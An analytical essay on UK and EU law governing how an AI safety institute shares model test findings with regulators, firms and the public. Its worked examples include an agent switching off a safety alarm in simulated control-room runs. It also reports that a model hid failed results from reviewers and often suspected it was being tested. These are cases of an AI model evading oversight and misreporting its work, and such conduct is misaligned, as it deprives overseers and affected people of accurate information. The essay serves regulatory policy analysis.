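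### A finding about credit advice

Suppose several lenders use the same AI model to advise their staff on loan applications. The institute invents 500 applicants and describes each to the model twice, in different words but with the same income, debts and payment history. For 90 of them, the model recommends approving the loan after one description and refusing it after the other. The testers also find a phrase that nearly always leads the model to recommend lending.

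Besides these results, the institute's file contains the developer's explanation of how it trained the model for lending and the names of the lenders that use it. It also contains records of real customers, which one lender supplied so that the testers could make their invented ones realistic.

An AI statute could copy Part 9, give the institute the function of warning people about unreliable models, and list the consumer-credit functions of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises lenders. The institute could then send a report to the FCA and publish a notice with different contents.

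| Item in the file | Report to the FCA | Public notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name and version, and the result of 90 in 500 | Yes | Yes |
| Invented applications | All of them | A few examples |
| Phrase that produces approval | Yes | No |
| Lenders that use the model | Yes | Depends on the purpose |
| How the developer trained the model | Only if the FCA needs it to find the cause | No |
| Real customers' records | Normally no | No |

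Whether information is sensitive can depend on who receives it. The approval phrase is sensitive if disclosed to the public, because dishonest applicants would use it. But the institute could reasonably conclude that telling the FCA serves the public interest, because the FCA could check whether anyone has already exploited the phrase.

The developer would probably object to the notice naming its model, since lenders might switch to a competitor. That could be significant harm, which brings in the third consideration. The name is necessary because a warning that "an AI model" gives inconsistent advice would help nobody. The institute should leave out the training method, which isn't necessary for the warning and is probably a trade secret. The FCA doesn't normally need the method either, because its job is to find out whether lenders are treating customers properly. Customers' records are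 private information, and the invented applications show the fault without them.

The hardest decision is whether to name the lenders. If the purpose of the notice is to help downstream developers check their products, the model's name is enough, because every lender knows which model it has bought. If the purpose is to help borrowers challenge a refusal, the institute would have a good argument for naming the lenders, because few borrowers know what software a bank uses and the model's name would be almost useless to them. The institute might still wait for the FCA's inquiries, because a lender whose staff double-check every recommendation could suffer unfairly. Writing the purpose as "enabling affected people to challenge decisions" would largely settle whether to name the lenders, while "informing the public" would leave that open.

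This finding would help the FCA enforce its rules on lenders. It would do less to hold the developer to its safety commitments, because those concern severe risks rather than everyday lending errors, and because the FCA supervises the lenders but not necessarily the company that made the model.

### What happens when the FCA receives it

The FCA works under a stricter secrecy rule, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. It bars the FCA from disclosing confidential information received for its functions under that Act without consent from both the person who supplied the information and the person it concerns. The ban also applies to anyone who obtains the information from the FCA, directly or indirectly. Section 349 allows the Treasury to create gateways by regulation, including some for the FCA's own public functions. But section 348 lacks Part 9's clause preserving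 disclosure powers in other laws. A breach is a crime under both regimes.

Section 348 does not cover information that is already lawfully public, or summaries that do not identify anyone. Once the FCA receives the institute's report, it must treat the unpublished parts as confidential, and it may be less free than the institute was to warn borrowers. The institute should therefore publish its own notice before or alongside its report to the FCA, rather than rely on the FCA to do so later.

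### Evidence on how the gateways work

There is little published evidence on whether Part 9 works well in practice. No official review seems to have measured how often authorities use the gateways or how long a disclosure takes, and the complaints the Law Commission collected in 2014 mostly concerned personal data.

The amendments give some indirect evidence. People bringing civil lawsuits had no gateway of their own until April 2007. Until April 2014, someone who received information privately under the first half of section 241 could not pass it on, but no express rule in that section stopped them from using it for their own ends. Parliament then replaced the whole overseas gateway. Each change corrected a list of purposes that was too short or too loose, and an AI safety institute's list would probably need correcting sooner because the technology changes every few months. Ministers can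 amend Schedules 14 and 15 by order, which is quicker than passing an Act.

The lists can also be hard for officials to use. *IDG55220*, a page of HMRC's staff manual, has a table of who may receive information through Schedule 15. The table begins with the law on testing gun barrels, and the page states that it is not exhaustive. An official who wants to share a finding may have to work out which statute gives the other body its functions and then check whether that statute is on the list.

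### Freedom of information

In 2026, AISI moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, as the government explains in its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. People still have the right to request AISI's findings under the Freedom of Information Act 2000.

Three exemptions matter most for test results. Section 41 protects information that an authority obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that the source or anyone else could sue over. The developer's account of how it trained the lending model would probably qualify, but the result of 90 in 500 would not, because the institute produced it. The exemption is absolute, so the authority does not carry out the Act's usual balancing of public interests. But a court can excuse a breach of confidence in the public interest, so officials have to consider whether it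 would.

Section 43, the exemption for trade secrets and commercial interests, requires the usual public interest test, and the government would probably have to rely on it to withhold the 90-in-500 result.

The ICO does not appear to have ruled on a request for AISI's test results. In the closest case, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), someone asked for the evaluation of pilot tests of AI tools for processing asylum applications. The ICO decided the Home Office could withhold it, partly under section 41 and partly under section 35, which protects the making of government policy. Since section 41 covers only information that a public body received from outside, a report that a contractor wrote for AISI may be easier to withhold than one by AISI's own staff.

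DSIT also won a case while it was still AISI's parent department. It had released some records of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the ICO let it withhold the rest to protect commercial interests and the "effective conduct of public affairs". Neither the public affairs exemption nor section 35 concerns trade secrets, so a mandate that dealt only with trade secrets would leave the government other grounds for refusing.

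Requests about AISI's routine business have gone better. In September 2024 someone asked about AISI's planned conference on safety frameworks in San Francisco. DSIT's *Response* (2024) came within a week and explained the selection criteria and expenses policy, but withheld the invitees' names as personal data. Ministers are less forthcoming about models. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google had with Gemini 3. In the answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister said the government gives no "running commentary" on such matters because of commercial and security sensitivities. Because this was a parliamentary question, the minister did not have to prove harm, as an official refusing an information request on commercial grounds must.

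### How a gateway could close the institute's files

A new secrecy law could remove that obligation. Section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act, *Prohibitions on disclosure* (2017), exempts any information that another law forbids an authority to disclose. This exemption is also absolute, so if Parliament gave the institute a general ban like section 237, officials could refuse requests for the information it covered without showing harm or weighing the public interest. The gateways would not help the person asking. According to the ICO's *s44 prohibitions on disclosure*, they permit disclosure for specific purposes, and answering an information request is a disclosure to the whole world.

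This has happened repeatedly under Part 9. Malcolm Dey, a dissatisfied customer of an internet retailer, asked how many similar complaints the government had received about the company. Officials first refused on grounds of commercial harm, which they would have had to justify (Mondaq, *Section 237(6) Of The Enterprise Act And FOI law*). The OFT then also cited section 44. That section was enough to decide the case, so the ICO never ruled on whether releasing the information would have harmed anyone (ICO, *Office of Fair Trading*, 2006). The Information Tribunal (2007) dismissed Dey's appeal.

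The *Kent County Council decision notice* (2013) records that the council could refuse a man's request for documents on his own complaints to it about the defrosted weight of frozen fish fillets. An authority may also decline to say whether it holds any relevant documents, as the ICO found in *Office of Fair Trading* (2014) when someone asked for documents on Jaguar Land Rover. An institute with the same protection might refuse to say whether it had tested a model.

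Section 237(6) once supported a respectable argument against this reading, because it preserves any duty to disclose that exists outside Part 9, and freedom of information looks like such a duty. Mondaq describes a split between England and Scotland over this argument, and Shepherd and Wedderburn (2007), a law firm, noted that government departments firmly believed Part 9 blocked requests. The English answer depends on the wording of section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act, which applies when another law prohibits disclosure "otherwise than under this Act". The ICO reads those words to mean that the Freedom of Information Act cannot itself lift the prohibition.

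Secrecy clauses have limits, and judges read them closely. In the Upper Tribunal's *PONI v IC and Rainey (section 44 FOIA)* (2025), Northern Ireland's Police Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against the police, relied on a secrecy clause in its own statute, but the judge ruled that the clause did not prohibit disclosure of the information in question. Requesters should not have to appeal to find out what Parliament meant.

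The safest design for the institute is a power to disclose with no general ban on disclosure. Parliament could allow disclosure for listed purposes despite any duty of confidence, and leave requests from the public to the ordinary exemptions. Developers might reasonably want more protection before handing over unreleased models. A narrow ban could cover the technical details they supply in confidence, but expressly exclude the institute's own results and the fact that it had tested a model.

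The bill would also have to bring the institute under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act automatically covers parts of government departments, but Parliament or ministers have to add most new independent bodies to its list of public authorities. Parliament left the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious science, off the list when it created the agency in 2022.

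## Britain's 2026 cyber security bill and the calls for an AI regulator

At the start of December 2026, Britain still had no law written for advanced AI models. The Labour government had promised one in the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, but the AI bill that the 2024 proposal tried to influence never appeared. Ministers instead added some powers over AI to a cyber security bill late in its passage through Parliament.

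### Regulation at the point of use

In July 2025 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether it planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister did not answer yes or no, but wrote that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

Under that policy, the medicines regulator checks a hospital's diagnostic software and the FCA checks how a bank lends, but nobody supervises the company that trained the model the hospital and the bank both use. If the fault lies in the model, these regulators need someone who has tested it to tell them. The policy therefore relies on testers sharing their findings with regulators, which the 2024 proposal would have written into law.

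Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) reproduces a Lords exchange from 16 June 2026 in which a peer said AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch. According to the peer, some of these could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and Anthropic released the models anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not dispute the account, but replied that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to advise companies and regulators, and that sector regulators knew the risks in their own fields best.

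Her answer is the clearest public sign that the government tells regulators something about particular models. But she described advice on defences, not the findings themselves. A regulator can tell banks to tighten their security without learning how easily testers got past the filter. Britain had tested both models before launch, but only the American government had used a power to withdraw them, and by the time of the exchange they were unavailable worldwide.

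More calls for legislation followed in September. Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reported that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates their work. The committee wanted a new body to oversee the entire AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). It also objected that large developers can pass legal liability on to the firms that deploy their models. These firms usually take on that liability without seeing AISI's results.

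On 23 September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", less than a month before it chose one.

### What the cyber security bill covers

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). It amends 2018 regulations that set security rules for essential services. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), those services include health, energy and water, and the bill adds data centres and managed IT providers, which run other organisations' computer systems. These firms must report serious attacks within 24 hours, and the bill raises fines for firms that skimp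 on security.

As introduced, the bill requires firms to send those reports to their cyber regulator and to the NCSC, and to submit a fuller report within 72 hours. Data centres and IT providers must also warn customers the attack is likely to affect. The regulator can demand information from the firms it oversees.

An AI developer could come under these rules as a supplier. The UK government says regulators will be able to designate "critical suppliers" to essential and digital services, who must then meet cyber security requirements. It has left the services' own supply-chain duties to secondary legislation (regulations that ministers make under an Act). Those duties might include security checks, contract terms and plans for keeping the service running.

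Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that if an energy company uses a model, both the model and its developer could fall within the bill, even if anyone can download the model. This is plausible for a developer who sells an AI agent directly to an electricity network. It is less convincing for one who posts a model online and has no dealings with the network, because the bill as introduced lets regulators designate only direct suppliers whose failure could cause serious disruption. In either case, the supplier rules cover the security of the service, not whether the developer kept its safety commitments.

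### Sharing information at home and abroad

The 2018 regulations already let cyber regulators share information with each other, the police and the national incident response team if this is necessary for enforcing the regulations, for national security or for dealing with crime. They may share only what is relevant and proportionate, and the recipient may not pass it on for an unrelated purpose without the regulator's agreement. The bill extends this sharing to other British public authorities. AISI would presumably qualify because it is part of the Cabinet Office, and the energy regulator Ofgem could then tell it about an attack that used an AI agent.

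In October 2026 the government narrowed the rules on sharing information abroad. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, information may go only to partners in the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

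Part 9 of the Enterprise Act relies mainly on conditions about what a foreign authority may do with the information. A list of countries is easier for officials to apply and gives developers firmer assurance about where their secrets could end up, but this one excludes Japan and Singapore, which both have AI safety institutes. AISI could presumably still send them its own test results by agreement, but not an incident report it had received from Ofgem through this gateway.

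Suppose AISI tests a new model in a simulated electricity control room. In 14 of 200 runs, the agent switches off an alarm that interferes with its task. A British network company is about to buy an agent built on this model.

The bill's duty to report attacks doesn't help here, because nothing has happened to the company's systems and the company doesn't know about the test. AISI could probably send the result to Ofgem, but the gateway would not require it to. Ofgem could then ask the company how it controls the risk. Ofgem's power to make the developer repair the model is much more doubtful, and it would first have to designate the developer as a critical supplier.

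### The October clause on AI

Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with "AI cyber and loss of control risks". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Ministers also wanted a way to identify and report near misses. One example is the malicious code that a software maintainer rejected during AISI's incident that summer. No essential service was harmed, so a rule limited to serious attacks on such services would not have covered it.

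A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper reports that it is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from happening again, and that regulations and a consultation with industry will follow. Smith, who opposes the clause, describes a much broader measure under which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refuse.

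Both descriptions could be right, because governments often take a wide power for a modest stated purpose and then decide through regulations how much of it to use.

| | Main part of the bill | October clause on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms within scope | Essential services, data centres, managed IT providers and designated suppliers | AI companies in any country, on Smith's reading |
| Who can demand information | The firm's cyber regulator | The government |
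| Who must hear of an incident | The regulator, the NCSC and some affected customers | For later regulations |
| Other matters for later regulations | Supply-chain duties | Most of the practical detail |

The clause therefore reaches model developers in principle, a real change from regulating AI at "the point of use", but they will not know what they have to report until ministers write the regulations. Those regulations should also settle what happens to the information afterwards. If an inspector learns that an agent escaped its controls at one company, that information will stay in one department unless the regulations allow the inspector to share it with AISI, the regulators of firms using the same agent, and the firms themselves.

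Smith's main complaint is that the clause would get too little scrutiny. Ministers tabled it at the last substantive stage for amendments in the Lords, and she expected a single day's debate on it. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) supports her on the timing. The Commons finished its own stages on 16 June, and the Lords committee that examines powers given to ministers reported on the bill in July, both before the clause existed.

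She also fears that companies will release models late in Britain, or not at all. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Britain had no AI law of its own, so the 7% must have other causes. The European Union has one, so the gap of four percentage points is more relevant, but it is small and other European rules may explain part of it.

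MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The bill had still not become law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office wrote that the government "will pass" it. The office also said the government would table a further amendment committing ministers to review whether the rules should cover government services. Leaving those services out had become harder to defend after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, probably carried out with the help of AI tools. Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill can receive Royal Assent.

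### Adviser or regulator

The October clause gives powers to the government but does not change AISI's status. People who want a fuller AI law disagree about whether AISI should stay an adviser, take on a regulator's powers or work alongside a new regulator. The finding about the alarm would be handled differently under each arrangement.

The 2024 proposal would keep AISI as a technical body that reports but does not punish, so that companies continue to cooperate with it. The Tony Blair Institute argues for waiting before setting up a new regulator because safety standards and the science of AI risk are still immature. A regulator created too early might spend years enforcing the wrong tests. The Tony Blair Institute's paper also asks the government to publish a timetable for any later bill, so that companies know what to expect.

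This arrangement would work only if AISI sent the 14-in-200 result to Ofgem and the law let Ofgem use it for enforcement. Ofgem would also need the test conditions, enough detail about the method to defend its decision, and a rule that the company or developer had broken.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, proposes in *Safety first?* (2024) that AISI and sector regulators should be able to block releases that look too unsafe and compel companies to hand over models, training data and documents. It cites reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it had requested. Even companies that do give access might let AISI test one version and then sell another, which *Safety first?* calls a "bait-and-switch".

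Their model is the regulation of medicines. A drug company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it, so the company has to produce the evidence the regulator asks for. The researchers argue that AISI will never have that influence over developers while it can only make suggestions. In June 2026, a peer told the Lords that the Ada Lovelace Institute considered the government's approach "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

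The same researchers think poorly of the tests that would support these powers. After talking to dozens of specialists, they concluded that developers can game existing tests, that small changes can override a model's safety features, and that testing a model reveals little about the safety of a product built on it. A court might ask why a regulator should ban a product on such evidence. The researchers answer that companies will help to develop better tests only once their sales depend on the results. That happened with medicines, but it took decades, and AI models, unlike drugs, change every few months.

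With these powers, AISI could act on the alarm finding without first passing it to anyone, by forbidding the developer to release the model for use in control rooms until the fault was fixed. Ofgem would still need to know, because a fix that works in AISI's simulation may fail in a real network. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants AISI and sector regulators to design tests for particular settings together. So a gateway would still be necessary, but a delay in using it would do less damage.

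Established safety regulators typically spend more than £100 million a year, and the researchers expect an AI regulator to need at least that much, perhaps funded by a levy on companies. They would make access a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. A large developer might accept that condition, but its own government may not let it, as the interruption of access in September 2026 showed. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had worked with the American government as well as the companies to keep AISI's early access.

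The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Commons published on 18 November, states that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Its list of ten gaps in the law includes the lack of powers to obtain models, verify safety claims, require incident reports and halt deployment. The committee also wanted the government to protect the voluntary cooperation and specialist staff on which AISI depends. A statutory regulator working alongside AISI would be the obvious way to provide the missing powers while protecting that cooperation and staff.

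The committee's strongest reason is constitutional. Testers can measure how often an agent switches off an alarm, but it is a political question how much of that risk the public should accept. The MPs want ministers who answer to Parliament to decide it. If an institute set the acceptable level of risk, ran the test and then banned the product, it would be judging its own work.

A separate regulator would also ease the problem of AISI's secret methods. AISI could tell the regulator that a model deserves attention and say roughly why. The regulator would then use its own powers to demand the developer's records or order an independent test, and would base any penalty on that evidence, so AISI would not have to reveal its test questions to defend the penalty. However, Parliament would have to require AISI to alert the regulator, because AISI would still depend on companies' goodwill.

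The main practical objection to an AI regulator is that it would be hard to staff. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, and a regulator would need equally skilled people to question AISI's findings. The two bodies would compete for them with each other and with the AI companies. A small regulator might manage by contracting out most of its testing, provided it did not use firms that the developers also hire.

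The report appeared a month after ministers tabled their clause. When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry, it said it would examine the bill's new protections (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It still concluded that Britain "does not have a legislative framework" for advanced AI, and counted access to models and incident reporting among the gaps. The MPs evidently did not regard a power to make regulations later as a substitute for model access or incident reporting.

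### The November letters

AISI's directors sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page warning on 29 November. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published it the next day, at his request, as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that they saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods. They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

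*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes the directors as writing that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also wrote that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. AISI could use that figure because Anthropic had chosen to report it, as no British law requires developers to tell the government how much of their research is done by AI.

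Faisal also describes AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which hid failed results from reviewers in 14 of 200 runs and suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. Any regulator that receives the test score would also need the 85% figure. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so 14 in 200 could be an underestimate.

The passages of the letter that Burnham and the press quoted describe the danger but do not ask for new powers. How the letter became public is still relevant to the sharing mandate. AISI's most serious warning so far was public within a day because the Prime Minister wanted it published. A prime minister who found it inconvenient could have withheld it, since AISI has no duty to publish and its directors work for the government.

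Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript. Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Under the transparency principle, developers would tell governments and the public what they know about risks and report incidents rapidly. For verification, independent experts would check how developers manage those risks, perhaps while working inside the companies. Burnham followed up the hearing in writing the same evening (*PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, Burnham, 2026).

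These principles are similar to the 2024 proposal, but they put the duty to disclose on developers and don't specify what AISI should pass on. They also have no legal force yet. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent, and hopes that the G20 group of large economies will agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

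Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, then said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would accept the new principles. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him government needed to intervene, but he did not say who should decide on redactions. An evaluator who depends on a company's permission usually has to accept its redactions. An expert placed inside the company under Burnham's third principle would be in the same position unless the law gave a public authority the final decision on what to remove.

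## The EU AI Act: one office that receives, shares and enforces

The European Union has given both testing and enforcement to its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office collects documents from AI developers, can test their models, supplies information to national regulators and handles the cases that may end in fines. It therefore needs no separate legal power to pass findings from testers to enforcers, which is the weakest part of the British proposals. The arrangement serves firms that build on the models less well, and developers may be guarded in what they write to an office that can punish them.

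The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products. The Act calls the makers of these models "providers" and the firms that build on them "downstream providers". In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to give the AI Office more power over finished AI products and postpone the rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment. It did not change developers' documentation duties.

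### What developers hand over

*Article 53* of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep a technical file describing how it trained and tested the model, including the results of its evaluations. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for the file. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, such as the model's architecture, size and training data, and the computing power and energy that went into it.

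Downstream developers get a less detailed document. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The minimum contents in Annex XII include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, input and output formats, the tools needed to connect the model to other software, and the type and origin of the training data, but not test results. A downstream firm could reasonably argue that it cannot understand a model's limitations without knowing which tests the model failed. The model's developer could reply that the results are confidential, because this duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. No such exception applies to the AI Office, which must receive the information and keep it confidential.

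The EU's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* also commits signatories to answer a downstream developer's request for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to produce the technical file or the downstream document, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

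The public is entitled only to a summary of the content used for training. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so it is of little use to anyone worried about safety. According to Margoni and King (2026), the Act deliberately gives sensitive information to narrow audiences in confidence and information essential to public accountability to everyone. That describes the structure well, but the Act does not treat a model's test results as essential to public accountability.

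Models with systemic risk are those advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Article 55 of the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives developers of these models four extra duties. They must test the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. Annex XI also requires them to include their testing methods and results in the technical file.

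### The Model Report and its public version

Article 55 leaves most of the detail to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), published in July. The code's safety and security chapter commits each signatory to write a safety framework, much as the companies promised at Seoul, and then a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. The company must give the AI Office the report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, provided the company first supplies an interim one.

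The company explains in the Model Report why it considers the risks acceptable, how large its margin for error is, and what would change that judgment. It describes its tests and safeguards and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check whether its summary is fair. It also attaches reports from independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A report by AISI could reach the AI Office this way if AISI's agreement with the developer allowed it.

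The AI Office receives all this without redactions, unless a national security law that binds the company requires them. Signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material if publishing it would make the safeguards less effective or if it is sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

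The first ground would cover a prompt that gets past a filter, which the phrase "respect trade secrets" in the 2024 proposal does not clearly do. The commercial ground is as broad as the one in the Seoul commitments, and the company again decides first what to remove. Here, though, an official in Brussels has the full text and can see what is missing. A company that removed an embarrassing test score as commercially sensitive would be taking a risk, but it might decide that the risk is small because the code has no procedure for the AI Office to restore the score to the public version.

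Signatories also accept deadlines for their first report of a serious incident. They have two days if a model is involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The code has limited legal force. Signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act, and the AI Office monitors whether they follow it. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

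### How far a test result travels

Suppose an Austrian firm sells software that ranks job applicants, built on an American developer's model. The AI Office doubts the American developer's documentation and tests the model with 400 pairs of invented CVs. The CVs in each pair are identical except that one shows a two-year break to care for a child. In 48 pairs, the model ranks the applicant with the break well below the other.

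The Austrian firm has no right to this result. No article requires the AI Office to send its own results to downstream developers, so they ordinarily receive only the developer's account. In the document the firm has, the developer may disclose only that the model can reflect biases in its training data. If the AI Office concludes that the document is inadequate, the Commission can require the developer to correct it, and the firm would then learn of the problem in the developer's words.

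Regulators are in a better position. Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale obey EU rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, an authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the underlying model can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant "without delay, and in any event within 30 days", whereas most British gateways allow disclosure without requiring it.

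However, the duty applies only if the Austrian authority is already investigating the recruitment software and has made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information elsewhere. If it has no reason to suspect the software, it won't ask, and the 48 pairs could stay with the AI Office. The AI Office also decides which information is relevant. The rules for recruitment software do not apply until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices do not apply until 2 August 2028, so national authorities have little occasion to use the procedure for now.

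Staffing and organisation may delay it further. The deadline for member states to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact was August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Austria's equality body, which enforces the law against discrimination, could also ask for the result. The amended Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request any information the market surveillance authority holds under the Act, if they need it for their work. The authority must provide it without undue delay, asking the company for it if necessary. The result could pass from Brussels to the Austrian authority and then to the equality body, but only if someone knew to ask for it at each step.

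| Recipient | Route to the result of 48 in 400 | Entitled to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Reasoned request to the AI Office | Yes, if it is stuck in an investigation and the AI Office thinks the result relevant |
| Equality body | Request to the market surveillance authority | Yes, if that authority has the result and the equality body needs it |
| Recruitment software firm | The developer's corrected documentation | No |
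| Job applicants | A public warning or published decision | No |

The AI Office has closer ties to national regulators when the same company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Office then supervises the product too, with exceptions such as medical devices, critical infrastructure and some financial services. It may appoint outside experts to help monitor these products, and the Digital Omnibus requires it to share the experts' findings with the relevant national authorities. Those authorities may therefore learn of a defect in OpenAI's own chatbot automatically, whereas information about the same defect in an Austrian firm's software is shared only on request.

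### Complaints and alerts

Firms that build on a model may also complain to the AI Office about suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A complaint must give reasons and enough detail for officials to assess it, with supporting documents where possible. If the Commission opens formal proceedings and later wants to drop them, it must first hear the complainant. The complainant doesn't get access to the Commission's file.

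A firm that lacks test results will struggle to write a convincing complaint about them. It can more easily complain that the developer ignored a request for information or supplied a document with obvious gaps. The firm must also give its name, and it may depend on the developer for the model that runs its business. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but a developer with few large customers might guess who had complained. Members of the public cannot use the Commission's general *AI Act complaints tool* to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55. People who work with AI companies can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

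The Act's rules for high-risk systems will give the firm some bargaining power once they apply. Article 25 requires a supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker of a high-risk product needs to comply with the law, and the Digital Omnibus made breaches of that duty punishable by fines. The firm could use this agreement to ask for the developer's bias tests, but it would still be relying on tests the developer ran or paid for.

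Article 90 allows the Act's scientific panel, whose experts must be independent of AI developers, to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission can then decide whether to use its investigative powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, as Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* sets out.

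An alert gives the AI Office a reason to test a model before anyone has complained or been hurt. But downstream developers would learn of the alert only if the Commission acted publicly or the panel's concerns leaked.

### What officials must keep confidential

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). It protects trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, as well as inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified material. Officials may request only strictly necessary data, and must delete it when they no longer need it for its original purpose. Deletion reduces the damage from a leak, but it could make it harder to notice that a developer's new model has the same fault as an earlier one.

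The protection of business secrets does not apply in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive. These include journalism, revealing wrongdoing in the public interest, and protecting a legitimate interest that the law recognises. Lawmakers wrote them mainly as defences for people companies might sue. An official who wanted to publish a developer's secret to protect patients could cite the legitimate-interest case, but would have little guidance on how a court would apply it.

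Article 78 is less restrictive about authorities sharing information with each other. It preserves their existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, but it does not create a power to warn, so an official has to find that power elsewhere. For AI products, the EU's market surveillance rules let authorities make a company alert users who are at risk. The corresponding list of measures for models, in Article 93, covers compliance, risk reduction and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, but does not mention telling the firms that use it.

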